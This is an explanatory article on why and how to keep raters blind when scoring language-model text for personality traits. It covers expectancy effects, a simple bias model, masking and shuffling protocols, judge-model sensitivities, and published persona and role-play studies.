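# Blind scoring of open-ended language model outputs for personality traits

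## What a rater of model-written text may know

Blind scoring means rating a piece of text without knowing how it was produced. In research on personality in language models, the text is usually a story, an interview or a conversation that a model wrote while playing an assigned character, and the rating is a number for a trait such as extraversion. That number should depend only on the text, but a rater who knows which character the researchers assigned may be influenced by that knowledge, and a reader of the results can't tell how much.

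A small hypothetical study shows where a rater's knowledge can enter. A researcher instructs a language model to play an extraverted character and asks for a short personal story that doesn't mention the character's personality. The researcher then makes the same request for an introverted character in a new conversation, and repeats both steps until there are fifty stories of each kind. A second language model reads the stories one at a time and rates how extraverted the writer seems, from 1 to 5. If the extraverted characters' stories average 4.4 and the introverted characters' stories average 1.9, the researcher will probably conclude that the instruction worked.

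In *PersonaLLM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every combination of high and low on five personality traits, 32 in all, and ran each one ten times. Each resulting character wrote an 800-word story. Five human raters per story scored 32 of the GPT-4 stories on all five traits, as did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one story, an extraverted character helps a band set up for a concert in the park. In another, an introverted character sits quietly at home with a novel until a neighbour needs a babysitter. All five human raters rated both writers correctly on extraversion.

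### Traits, personas and conditions

A trait is a fairly stable tendency in how someone behaves, thinks and feels. Psychologists most often describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five, which they arrived at by analysing statistically which descriptions of people tend to go together:

- **Openness:** curiosity and imagination, with an interest in ideas and art.
- **Conscientiousness:** being organised, reliable and thorough.
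- **Extraversion:** sociability, energy, assertiveness.
- **Agreeableness:** kindness and a readiness to trust and cooperate.
- **Neuroticism:** a tendency to anxiety, low mood and irritation. Some researchers score its opposite, emotional stability.

*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) used another scheme, HEXACO, which has six traits, including one for honesty and humility that the Big Five lacks.

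A persona is the character or trait profile that researchers tell, steer or train a model to express. A condition is the arm of the experiment that produced a given text, such as "high extraversion" or "no persona". In the miniature study, each condition is a line in a prompt. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, instead added a vector corresponding to a trait to the model's internal activations, so each condition is a trait plus a number for the strength of the steering. The rater is the person or model that scores the text, and a judge model is a language model used as a rater.

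### Why researchers score free text

Many researchers give the model a personality questionnaire, which is simpler than scoring its writing. Jiang and colleagues gave their GPT-4 characters a standard 44-item questionnaire, and the extraverts and introverts scored more than five standard deviations apart on extraversion. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge tested 18 models and found that some gave reliable and valid questionnaire scores when prompted in specific ways. The evidence was stronger for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions.

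Questionnaire answers can change for reasons unrelated to personality. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LMLPA*, reversed the order of the answer options and compared the two sets of answers. Agreement was 0.401 on weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. They also object to the questions themselves, since an item about being moody presupposes moods. They instead ask the model open-ended questions and have a judge model score the answers. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) concludes that human personality theory and its methods don't suit language models at all. That seems too strong given the results on the 18 models, but the answers are sensitive to wording.

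A more specific worry in research on personas is that a model might answer a questionnaire like an extravert but not write like one. Wigler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Han and colleagues in which persona instructions changed questionnaire answers without a matching change in behaviour on tasks. Wigler and colleagues suspect that the one-sentence personas in that experiment gave too little detail. Frising and Balcells found a similar gap with steering. Their vectors reliably changed which self-descriptions a model picked from a list of ten but had little visible effect on its answers to open-ended prompts, so a questionnaire alone would have made the steering look more successful than it was.

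So free text gets closer to what users of a persona will meet. But it has no scoring key as a questionnaire does, so a rater has to judge it, and the rater's beliefs become part of the measurement. In the terms of a review by Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, the miniature study combines the problems of whether a model can exhibit a personality and whether a rater can recognise one, which the field often treats separately.

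### What the score measures

A score of 4 for extraversion is more safely read as the impression of a fairly extraverted writer that the text gave this rater than as proof that the model is extraverted, or even that it has a personality. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats its scores this way, as estimates of perceived personality expression. The short name for this is trait expression, meaning how strongly a text shows a trait, whatever anyone intended.

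Persona fidelity is a different quantity. It measures how well the text matches the persona that the researchers assigned, and the two quantities can differ widely. Nagao and colleagues had GPT-5.2 hold conversations under every combination of six personality settings, three roles (chat partner, shop assistant, customer) and three styles (emotional, rational, or none specified), and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score them. For openness, the role accounted for about 42% of the variation in scores when no style was specified, and the instruction to be open for about 25%. For conscientiousness in ordinary chat, the style accounted for 64% and the instruction to be conscientious for under 7%. For neuroticism, the instruction accounted for far more of the variation than anything else. A low conscientiousness score may therefore be accurate even when the character was instructed to be conscientious.

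A rater doesn't need to know the assigned persona for researchers to measure fidelity, because they can compare the blind scores with the persona afterwards. Jiang and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or 5 as "high" and 1 or 2 as "low", then checked how often that matched the assigned trait. For extraversion, individual human raters who didn't know that an AI had written the stories matched it 68% of the time, a majority vote of those raters 84%, and GPT-4 97%. Wigler and colleagues built personas from the questionnaire profiles of 290 real people, had a model write a life story for each, and correlated a judge model's trait scores for the stories with the original profiles. The average correlation was 0.75, and the correlation for extraversion was 0.825.

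Mixing trait expression and persona fidelity in one score loses information. Suppose the introverted character in the miniature study writes a story about throwing a party and enjoying it. The story's trait expression is high, perhaps a 5, but its persona fidelity is poor. A rater who knows about the assignment might reason that an introvert's party must be quiet and give the story a 3, which measures neither quantity.

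### Five things a rater may know

A judge's prompt that discloses as little as possible might read, "Read the story below. Rate its writer from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism." It omits where the story came from and which of the five traits the researchers care about. Each row of the table adds one more piece of information for the judge.

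| What the rater knows | How the prompt would change |
|---|---|
| That an AI wrote the text | Add: "A language model wrote this story." |
| Which model or method wrote it | Add: "The writer is GPT-4, working from a one-line character description." |
| Which trait the researchers are scoring | Replace the list of five with: "Rate its writer's extraversion." |
| Which level or persona they assigned | Add: "The writer had instructions to be an introvert." |
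| What they hope to find | Add: "We expect introverts' stories to score lower than extraverts' stories." |

Knowing that an AI wrote a text can affect a rater's scores, even though it gives no hint about extraversion. In the *PersonaLLM* experiment, telling human raters about AI authorship weakened the match between their ratings and the assigned traits.

A rater's knowledge of the model or method matters most when researchers are comparing models or methods. If a study compares prompting with steering, a rater who knows the method knows the condition, and one who expects steering to be weak may see weak effects in the steered text. Judge models may also favour text that resembles their own, so Nagao and colleagues chose a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the text.

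The trait being scored is the hardest thing to hide, since a rater can't score extraversion without some idea of what it is. But a researcher can easily hide which trait the experiment varies by asking for ratings of all five. Wigler and colleagues went further and had their judge answer all 60 items of the HEXACO questionnaire on the writer's behalf, then computed the trait scores themselves.

When most people call scoring blind, they mean that the rater doesn't know the assigned level. Knowing the level also tends to reveal the fifth item, the researchers' hypothesis. A rater who learns that the writer was told to be an introvert, and who then has to rate extraversion, can easily guess what the researchers expect. A rater who knows the hypothesis but not the level assigned for a particular story can't apply that expectation to it, unless the story itself gives the level away.

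A study can blind raters to one fact about a text but not another, and published studies usually do. Jiang and colleagues told a randomly chosen group of human raters that an AI had written the stories, and did not tell the rest. Both groups had to infer the assigned traits from the stories, so both were blind to the persona, but only the uninformed group was blind to AI authorship.

The judge prompt in the experiment by Nagao and colleagues withholds the assigned trait and style, doesn't mention AI, and includes the instruction to "Evaluate observed behavior, not assumed background personality." But it identifies the speaker as a salesperson or a customer where that applies. When the model had no trait instruction, the judge gave higher conscientiousness scores in those roles than in casual chat. The model may have written more conscientious dialogue when the conversation was about the sale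 of a microwave oven. The judge's scores may also reflect a stereotype of how salespeople behave. The design can't separate the two explanations, and removing the word "salesperson" might not have helped much, because a conversation about buying a microwave makes the roles fairly obvious.

Without a separate rater, there may be no blinding at all. A researcher who reads the outputs of their own steering experiment to see whether it worked will normally know all five things.

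### Expectancy effects

The worry about what raters know is much older than language models. In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, but in 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that it was responding to small movements its questioners made without realising it. *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (Rosenthal, 1963) describes two studies in which Rosenthal and his colleagues told half of their student experimenters that their rats came from clever stock and the other half that theirs came from dull stock. The rats' breeding did not differ in this way, but the students with "clever" rats reported better learning, which psychologists call an expectancy effect. When the researchers explained the deception at the end of one study, the students with "dull" rats thought it was an ingenious trick to play on the others, and maintained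 that their own rat really had been dull. The effect can also reverse, since experimenters whom Rosenthal and his colleagues paid more, or instructed more openly, to get a particular result tended to get the opposite. A rater who knows what the researchers hope for might likewise lean against it.

These cases mix two mechanisms. An observer can change the subject's behaviour, as the questioners did with Hans, or misread it, seeing a hesitation in the maze as stupidity in one rat and caution in another. Someone rating a finished story can misread it but cannot influence it, since the words are already written. Influence is still possible while the text is being produced. In a conversation, for example, a partner who knows that the other speaker is meant to be anxious might ask more worrying questions. Nagao and colleagues gave the conversation partner in their experiment only a role.

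That makes the rater's part of the problem easier to study than it was in the rat experiments. A rat learns from its first run through a maze, but a researcher can give a judge model the same story twice, with and without the sentence about the introvert, and the first reading won't affect the second. If the scores differ by more than they do between two runs of an identical prompt, the sentence caused the difference.

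## The case for keeping raters blind

When a rater knows which condition each text came from, the reported gap between extraverts and introverts reflects both the real difference between the texts and the rater's beliefs.

Suppose the rater takes every story to come from either a "high" or a "low" character, and that believing "high" instead of "low" raises the score by b points. Let pH be the share of stories in the high condition that the rater believes to be high, and pL the share in the low condition. The belief adds b × pH to the high condition's average score and b × pL to the low condition's. The measured gap D is then

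D = T + b(pH − pL)

where T is the real difference in the text, meaning the gap this rater would report while holding the same belief about every story. The table sets T at 1.1 points on the five-point scale and b at 0.5.

| Rater | pH | pL | Added by belief | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed of every condition | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Guesses right 80% of the time in each condition | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
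| Fully blind, guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Believes every story is "high" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The informed rater overstates the difference by 45%. The rater in the last row is wrong about half the stories but reports the right gap, because the error is the same in both conditions. So beliefs distort the gap when they track the condition. If a rater guesses right with probability a in each condition, pH − pL equals 2a − 1, so 60% of the bias remains at 80% accuracy. A rater who never sees a label can still reach that accuracy if the stories reveal their condition, which is called leakage.

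Scoring a thousand stories instead of a hundred narrows the error bars around 1.6 but doesn't move the estimate towards 1.1. Averaging several informed raters doesn't remove the bias either if they all lean in the same direction. If the persona instruction had no effect (T = 0), an informed rater would still report a gap of 0.5, and with enough stories that gap would be statistically significant. The researcher can't subtract the bias afterwards, because informed scores give only the sum of T and b. Blind scoring removes b without anyone having to know how large it is.

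The equation is a simplification, because b will vary from story to story. Raters can be unsure, and a story that already scores a 5 has no room to move up. b can also be negative, as it was for Rosenthal's better-paid experimenters, and blinding protects against bias in either direction.

Medical researchers have measured the effect of blinding in clinical trials, where an assessor who knows which patients got the treatment may see more improvement in them. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of studies that compare trials with one another, found no detectable effect of unblinded assessors when it pooled objective and subjective outcomes. For subjective outcomes on a continuous scale, however, a single analysis found that unblinded assessment exaggerated the treatment effect by 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.40. *Blinded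 Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* cites earlier reviews that put the exaggeration at 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome. The results for subjective outcomes are the relevant ones here because a rating of extraversion is subjective, although the size of the effect in doctors is weak evidence of its size in judge models. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* adds that no method of analysis can reliably correct for such bias afterward.

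### The protocol

For the hundred stories in the miniature study, a blind procedure would run as follows.

1. Strip the system prompts, condition labels and file names from everything the rater will see.
2. Give each story a random identifier.
3. Shuffle the stories from both conditions together.
4. Have the judge model score one story per call.
5. If the rater compares stories in pairs, randomise which one comes first.
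6. Leave the hypothesis out of the rater's instructions.
7. Keep the key that links identifiers to conditions apart until scoring ends.

Removing statements of the condition is called condition masking, and it is easy to do incompletely. The prompt that produced a text often reveals the condition most clearly. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, one low-openness prompt begins "I'm extremely unintelligent, extremely unanalytical" and continues through ten more adjectives. A researcher who pastes the whole conversation log into the judge's prompt, instead of the response alone, includes all twelve adjectives. File names can also affect scores. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, found that changing only the stated file name moved three judge models' scores for a single document by as much as 0.39 to 0.85 points out of 10, depending on the judge.

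Other traces are less obvious. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, replaced directory names with blind identifiers and redacted the names of models and vendors in the agents' own text. It also withheld the cost per token, which can identify the vendor. Raters also shouldn't see scores from an earlier round, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that a prior score in the prompt compromises a judge's independence. In a steering experiment, the traces might be a spreadsheet column showing the steering strength or a folder called "extravert_final".

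Identifiers have to be random because raters can soon work out what orderly ones stand for. If stories 1 to 50 come from the extraverts, a human rater may well notice by story 60. Raters can also learn what the letters mean in a side-by-side comparison if "response B" always comes from the same method. In *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), a program draws new labels for each evaluator and each sample, so there is no stable pattern to learn. It also checks that every condition appears exactly once in each comparison, and excludes the comparison if a label is missing or duplicated.

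Shuffling the stories guards against contrast and drift. If a researcher puts all fifty extraverts' stories in one batch and all fifty introverts' stories in another, a rater who judges each story against its neighbours will find a sociable story ordinary among forty-nine other sociable stories. This contrast shrinks the gap between the two groups' scores. Drift is a change in the rater's standards over time. If the rater is stricter in the second batch than in the first, the change affects only one group's scores and can widen or narrow the gap.

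In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three judge models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, each with all 30 in a new random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection but 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance, and the other two judges' rates differed in the same direction. Strictness also varied between batches. By their estimate for GPT-5.4-mini, a proposal with an even chance of acceptance in a typical batch would have roughly a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient and a 25% chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter. With only one batch per condition, a lenient batch would be indistinguishable from a real difference between the conditions.

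Human raters also get tired. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant rated 620 responses from ten models. The researchers used a Latin square, a balanced set of orders, to spread fatigue evenly over models and questions.

Shuffling spreads these errors across the conditions but leaves them in the individual scores, which is the reason to score one response per call. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, gave five open-weight models 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25, then regrouped the same items into new batches. On two ambiguous tasks, rating harmful comments and grading short answers, regrouping changed 11–22% of the decisions, compared with 4–8% for renaming the items or rewording the instructions. One model graded a correct student answer as correct on its own, partially correct in two batches, and correct in a third. This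 happens because a model writing its twelfth verdict has the other 24 items and its own eleven earlier verdicts in its context.

A researcher who checked only the judge's accuracy would probably miss this, because agreement with human labels hardly moved. On an easier task, star ratings of reviews, only 3–4% of decisions changed, but rating a personality from a story is surely closer to the ambiguous tasks. The five models had only 4 to 9 billion parameters. For four larger models, 6–15% of decisions changed, so current frontier judges may be more consistent still. But single calls need not cost much more, since a provider can store the shared instructions and reuse them, which Xie and Alanwar recommend. Single calls also help with blinding, because a judge that sees forty stories at once can detect that they come in two kinds and may infer the study's design.

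Shuffling the calls is still useful when each call contains only one story. The order of the stories no longer affects what the judge reads, but a provider may change the model behind a name halfway through a run, or send some requests to different servers. Popov ran nearly 11,000 calls in a randomised order and found afterwards that the calls to one judge had gone by two routes. The scores didn't differ significantly between the routes, but if they had, the random order would have kept the difference from affecting only one condition.

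Shuffling doesn't correct every comparison, however. Li and Ding simulated two groups of items with the same average quality, one much more varied than the other, and compared their acceptance rates over many shuffled batches. The varied group had the higher acceptance rate in 83% of simulations with 30 batches and in 98% with 150. The probability of acceptance is a curved function of quality, and in the lower part of the curve a group's strong items gain more acceptances than its weak items lose. A persona study could have this problem if it asked the judge a yes-or-no question ("Is this writer extraverted?") and one condition produced more varied stories. To avoid it, Li and Ding estimate quality with a statistical model instead of averaging the verdicts.

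Randomising the order of responses matters when raters see them side by side. If a rater tends to prefer the first response, and the researcher always puts the new method's response first, that tendency will look like a preference for the new method. For *Beyond Static Personas* (2026), a study of personality steering, five graduate students in psychology ranked four responses to each question, with the method names hidden and the order randomised.

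Masking and shuffling make it harder to tell which condition a story came from, which lowers pH − pL. Withholding the hypothesis lowers b, because a rater who doesn't know what the researchers hope to find has less reason to shift a score even after guessing the condition. The bias is the product of these two terms, and the stories may reveal their condition whatever the researcher does, so it's worth reducing both. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* similarly recommends that laboratory and field researchers conceal which subjects received the treatment and, ideally, the purpose of the study as well.

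Hiding the key to the conditions matters because scoring involves other decisions besides the scores. Someone has to repeat failed calls, settle disagreements between raters and decide what to do with a story that stops mid-sentence. A researcher who can see the conditions may unintentionally make these decisions differently for each condition. *SGHA* (2026) froze all outputs before the judges saw any, and used the key only after scoring. *Everything but the Software* (2026) used random identifiers and a shuffled order, but acknowledges that the researcher who prepares the material isn't automatically blind, and that its guidance changed after the first round of AI scoring.

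A human check in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) comes close to the full procedure. The researchers steered two models at strengths of −2, 0 and +2 and sampled 180 open-ended responses. Two annotators who had taken no part in the experiments scored the responses in different orders, without seeing the model's name, the steering strength or the automated score. One of the study's authors settled the seventeen cases where their scores differed by three points or more. This author was also blind to the model, strength and automated score, which could easily have been revealed at this stage.

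### Scoring by software that sees only the text

Researchers can go further and use a rater that cannot receive a label. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, Serapio-García and colleagues scored social media posts with Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained on people's status updates to predict personality from writing. It takes in text and returns trait scores, with no prompt in which to mention a persona.

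The researchers built 2,250 simulated profiles by combining 50 short biographies with nine levels of each Big Five trait, from extremely low to extremely high. For each profile, four models (Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o) answered a 300-item personality questionnaire and then wrote batches of status updates. The researchers could then compare the trait level in each prompt with the questionnaire score and the software's score for the posts.

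The software's scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 for people in earlier research. The correlation between the software's scores and the prompted levels, averaged over the five traits, ranged from 0.68 for Flan-PaLM to 0.82 for GPT-4o. The weakest correlation for a single trait was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM, and the strongest was 0.89, for agreeableness in GPT-4o.

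These results are good evidence that persona prompts change the writing itself, because raters' beliefs about the condition can't have produced them. The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks because the simulated profiles were spread evenly from one extreme to the other, while most people are near the middle, and a wider spread raises a correlation even if the scoring is no more precise. The prompts also contained many trait adjectives, which a model could copy into its posts. Serapio-García and colleagues chose status updates partly because they thought copying was less likely there. Blind scoring can't determine whether copying a word like "talkative" should count as expressing the trait.

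Programs that are blind in this way are less flexible than judge models. A program trained on people's status updates may misread an 800-word story or a conversation with a shop assistant, whereas a judge model can score almost any text against almost any definition of a trait. For most studies, the practical choice is therefore a judge model or a person, with the condition hidden.

### Blind to the method but not to the persona

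*PsyAgent* (Meng and Chen, 2026) used human raters to test whether a detailed character card produces more faithful characters than a plain persona description. The card, part of a system also called PsyAgent, gives a model a Big Five profile, a life history and guidance for different social settings.

Thirty descriptions that GPT-4o had written for an existing benchmark each went through three scripted conversations: a disagreement at work under a deadline, a conflict in a relationship, and reflection after a setback. Each combination produced two transcripts with the same user lines, one from the plain description and one from the card, for a total of 90 pairs. Three raters scored every pair. The transcripts were marked only A and B, and a hidden key recorded which was which.

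On a seven-point scale, average trait fidelity was 4.23 without the card and 4.84 with it, a difference of 0.61 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.82). Persona consistency improved more, from 4.07 to 4.91, and naturalness improved less, from 4.52 to 4.81. Agreement among the raters was moderate. The reliability of their averaged scores was between 0.56 and 0.65, depending on the scale, and Krippendorff's alpha for which transcript they preferred was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

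The raters didn't know which method had produced each transcript, but they saw the original persona description next to each pair. This does limited damage to Meng and Chen's comparison of the methods. If reading that a character is anxious makes a rater see more anxiety, it probably does so in both transcripts, and the shift largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The shift remains in the individual scores, so the 4.84 is weaker evidence of how faithful the characters are than the 0.61 is of the card's advantage. Nobody rated the transcripts without the description, so the study doesn't show how strongly readers would have perceived the traits unprompted.

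Meng and Chen randomly chose the order of the two transcripts once for each pair, and all three raters of the pair saw the same order. Within each script, the card's transcript came first in 15 pairs and second in the other 15. If raters gave whichever transcript they read first an extra 0.3 points, the card's advantage would rise by 0.3 in half the pairs and fall by 0.3 in the other half, so the average would still be 0.61.

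The shared order affects the agreement figures. If three raters ignored the content and always preferred the first transcript, a shared order would make them agree on every pair, and Krippendorff's alpha would be 1. With a separate order for each rater, the same habit would give an alpha near 0. Real raters surely don't behave this way, but some of the 0.52 may come from shared position rather than shared judgement. The shared order also prevents a position effect from averaging out across the three ratings of a pair, which makes the result for any single pair less certain. *PsychoAgent* (2026), a smaller study with 27 outputs, gave each of its five raters a separately randomised order, which avoids the problem without extra work.

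### Whether a judge model needs blinding at all

These reasons for blinding human raters might not apply to judge models. Rosenthal's experimenters were students with a reason to please. When a researcher calls a judge model afresh for each story, the model has no access to the previous story and doesn't benefit from a large gap, so wishful thinking seems unlikely to affect its scores.

But b in the equation is only the amount by which the score moves when the belief about the condition changes, whether or not the rater wishes for a particular result. For a language model, a sentence in the prompt can have the same effect as a belief, because the model computes the probability of each possible score from all the words it has been given. The probability of a 4 given the story and the rating scale may differ from the probability of a 4 given the story, the scale and "The writer had instructions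 to be an introvert." A researcher would have to test whether the two are equal for a particular judge. The sentence is also relevant to the task, since anyone judging how extraverted a writer is would take it into account, so a judge that is good at using its whole prompt may use this part as well.

Popov's judges worked under the conditions the objection describes. Every call was an independent conversation that asked only for a number, yet the file name still changed their scores. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adding one sentence that said a famous investor backed a business model raised its ratings.

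Scoring each output in a fresh call removes some of the problems of human raters, because the judge model doesn't tire and its earlier verdicts can't influence the next one. A judge model can therefore do without some of the precautions that people need, but it still needs masking. Masking also matters because the researcher has a stake in the result and still chooses the judge, writes its prompt and decides which failed calls to repeat.

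## The case for telling raters the persona or the trait

Masking also removes information that a rater may need. Some researchers therefore name the trait in the rater's instructions or supply the whole persona. They accept some risk of an expectancy effect to get a better-informed score.

The argument for telling raters the persona is most convincing when they are scoring persona fidelity. Suppose a persona describes a retired nurse who never learned to drive, and the model writes a story in which she drives to her medical school reunion. A rater who has read the persona will notice both mistakes. A blind rater will see an ordinary story about a sociable doctor, and even an accurate rating of her extraversion won't record either mistake.

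A rater who only has to score a trait needs a definition of it but doesn't need to know the persona. If one rater takes extraversion to mean talkativeness and another takes it to mean confidence, they will disagree about a quiet, self-assured character even if they read the story the same way.

Context can also change what a sentence means. "Wonderful, another party" is enthusiastic from one speaker and sarcastic from another. A shop assistant who greets every customer warmly is doing a job, so the greeting is weaker evidence of extraversion than the same greeting from a stranger on a train. People who use a role-playing app have usually chosen the character themselves, so a rater who knows the persona reads the text more as those users will.

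A judge can get much of this context without the persona, though. The question, the scene and the earlier conversation are enough to recognise a shop assistant at work. Sarcasm is harder to recognise this way. If nothing in the story settles how to read "Wonderful, another party", a judge who knows that the writer was told to be an introvert will probably read it as sarcastic. A user might well do the same, but the low extraversion score would then come from knowing the assignment. The persona helps a judge most when the text is ambiguous, but that is also when expectations can change the score most.

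### What judge instructions give away

Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, changed models' traits by adjusting individual neurons and had ChatGPT rate the models' answers to questions about everyday situations. The judge's prompt includes the name of one trait, some signs of it, the question and the answer, with instructions to rate how strongly the answer reflects the trait, from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest). The prompt also discloses that an AI assistant wrote the answer, but not how the researchers changed the model or in which direction.

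Such a prompt hides the direction only if the researchers use the same trait name in every condition. If they asked about "introversion" for the introverted answers and "extraversion" for the extraverted ones, the name would reveal the condition. Deng and colleagues also had five people rank the answers that different methods produced for the same side of a trait. Those raters needed to know which side the answers were meant to show, but as in the PsyAgent comparison, knowing it did little to favour one method over another.

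Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) adapted this prompt in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, which steered five open-weight models towards the high and low ends of each Big Five trait. One of their questions asks whether the respondent would spend two free hours with friends at a café or alone with a book. Any judge could tell which trait it is about, so leaving out the trait's name would have hidden very little.

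Their version labels both ends of the scale, with 1 for a very low reflection of the trait and 5 for a very high one. A judge can infer from the labels that some answers will be low, but not which ones. However, the prompt lists only signs of the high end. For extraversion, it lists signs such as sociability, assertiveness and talkativeness, but not reserve or a liking for solitude. A judge may therefore give a 1 both to a clearly introverted answer and to one that has nothing to do with sociability. Ministral-8B's unsteered answers already averaged 1.0 on neuroticism, so steering the model towards calm couldn't lower the score. It's also unclear from the score whether the unsteered answers were calm or just gave no sign of anxiety.

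Describing both poles reduces this problem. *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave its human raters a definition that linked low extraversion to being reserved and quiet, and high extraversion to being outgoing and energetic. Raters gave a 3 to a response that fitted neither description. Each scenario came from healthcare, tutoring or customer support and concerned one trait, which the raters knew. They read two responses from the same model under two settings, in random order, and rated each one separately. They justified each score in a sentence or two that referred only to that trait.

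This is a good compromise for a comparison between two settings. The raters had the definition they needed and knew that the settings differed, but they didn't know which response came from which setting. By contrast, the researchers labelled the responses by setting for GPT-5, the judge model in the same study. They also told it which way they expected each trait to move and asked it whether the scores had moved that way. The human and judge scores correlated at 0.87, but a correlation can stay that high even if one rater exaggerates every difference.

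Role-playing studies give raters the most information about the persona. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the scoring instructions for CoSER, a dataset of scenes from novels. The judge receives profiles of the characters and the original scene, then deducts points for flaws in a simulated version. The flaws include several that a blind rater couldn't check: a tone that doesn't suit a character's education, behaviour that conflicts with their personality, and knowledge of events that haven't happened to them yet.

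One of the dialogues is between Katniss and President Snow from *The Hunger Games*. The judge marks Katniss down because she talks and asks questions, when she says almost nothing in the original scene. A blind rater would probably have called her assertive, which would describe the text fairly but miss the error. The judge also marks Snow down for using a metaphor, because he speaks more plainly in the original. That objection is much weaker, since a character may use a metaphor in one scene and not in another. Li and colleagues see the judge's reasoning as a sign that it relies too heavily on the reference and checks the dialogue against it point by point.

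In a study of extraverts and introverts, however, a full persona would also tell the rater the condition of every text.

### A judge that knew the test

Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, built a simulator that lets lawyers practise depositions (interviews under oath before a trial) on witnesses with assigned characters, such as cooperative, evasive or combative. Claude Sonnet 5 played the witnesses and, with a different prompt, scored their answers. Every scoring prompt named the test, and also gave the witness's character where the rubric required it. None included the simulator's internal numbers for qualities such as composure.

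In one test, the lawyer asks a cooperative witness whether they would personally say they "dropped the ball". The rater scores how far the witness accepts the blame, the kind of reply they give, and how cooperative their tone is. The scoring prompt labels the test only "AC2", but its definitions make the purpose fairly obvious. In 297 of 300 cases (99%), the witness avoided a full admission while staying in character. Because all 300 witnesses were cooperative, the rater's expectations about cooperative people could have changed that rate but could not have created a difference between types of witness.

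Another test shows why blinding is sometimes impossible. The researchers asked evasive witnesses three trivial questions, such as whether they had understood the question, and three about sensitive facts in the case. On a scale from 0 to 2, evasion averaged 0.45 for the trivial questions and 1.02 for the sensitive ones. A judge has to read the question to decide whether the answer evades it, so the judge can also tell whether the question is trivial or sensitive.

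The risk is greater when the scores compare different characters. In a third test, the lawyer asks the same question five times. The researchers predicted that combative witnesses would show irritation first, then evasive ones, then cooperative ones, and the scores followed that order. A judge that knew which witnesses were combative might have detected their irritation sooner, and so produced part of that order itself.

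Vetticaden and colleagues state that their judge "was not blinded to the evaluation condition" and describe its scores as "rubric-based behavioral measurements rather than blinded classification of an unknown experimental condition." This is reasonable when the rubric asks whether a witness admitted fault, because the text usually shows the answer. It is less reassuring for tone or irritation, where two careful readers could disagree. The people who checked samples of the judge's work received the same definitions as the judge, so that any disagreement would come from how they applied the rubric. They also received a description of each test.

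The same study also provides evidence that raters need context. Three legal professionals compared pairs of short exchanges, one from a real deposition and one from the simulator, and chose the more plausible. One found neither exchange plausible in 5 of 50 pairs, and another in 8 of 49, although every pair contained genuine testimony. Vetticaden and colleagues point out that real testimony can look odd when a reader sees only an excerpt. These raters had the case background and the preceding dialogue but didn't know which exchange was real, so a study can give raters context and still keep them blind.

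### When extra information misleads a judge

Those who favor telling raters the persona or trait assume that a judge with more relevant information will judge better. Li and colleagues tested this with six judge models and 1,056 pairs of responses to twelve kinds of task, including coding and open-ended questions. An existing benchmark had established which response in each pair was better. Li and colleagues counted how often the judges gave the better response the higher score, with and without a reference answer.

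The reference answer raised the accuracy of all six judges, by 0.57 to 4.74 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 gained the most, going from 69.24% to 73.98%. Li and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini edit the worse response in each pair to resemble the reference in wording and structure, with instructions to leave its facts and quality unchanged. On these edited pairs, the reference lowered the accuracy of all six judges, by 0.19 to 4.50 points. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 59.72% to 58.06%, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, lost the most.

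The reference affected DeepSeek-V3 more than its loss of 1.66 points suggests. The edits lowered its score by 9.5 points without the reference and 15.9 points with it, so the reference made it considerably easier to mislead. But the loss without the reference also casts doubt on the edits, because phrases borrowed from a good answer may have improved some of the bad ones.

Scoring rubrics had smaller effects. They changed accuracy on the ordinary pairs by −0.25 to +3.28 points and lowered it by 0.11 to 2.21 points on responses that GPT-4o-mini had edited to exploit the rubric.

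The role-play experiment is closer to persona research. It used scenes from CoSER and gave the judges the character profiles. For each scene, a model picked two to four stereotypes from the characters' profiles and changed 5–10% of the dialogue to match them. Li and colleagues counted a success if a dialogue's score rose by at least 10 points. They also reported a baseline for unaltered dialogues, which presumably reflects how much the judges' scores vary anyway.

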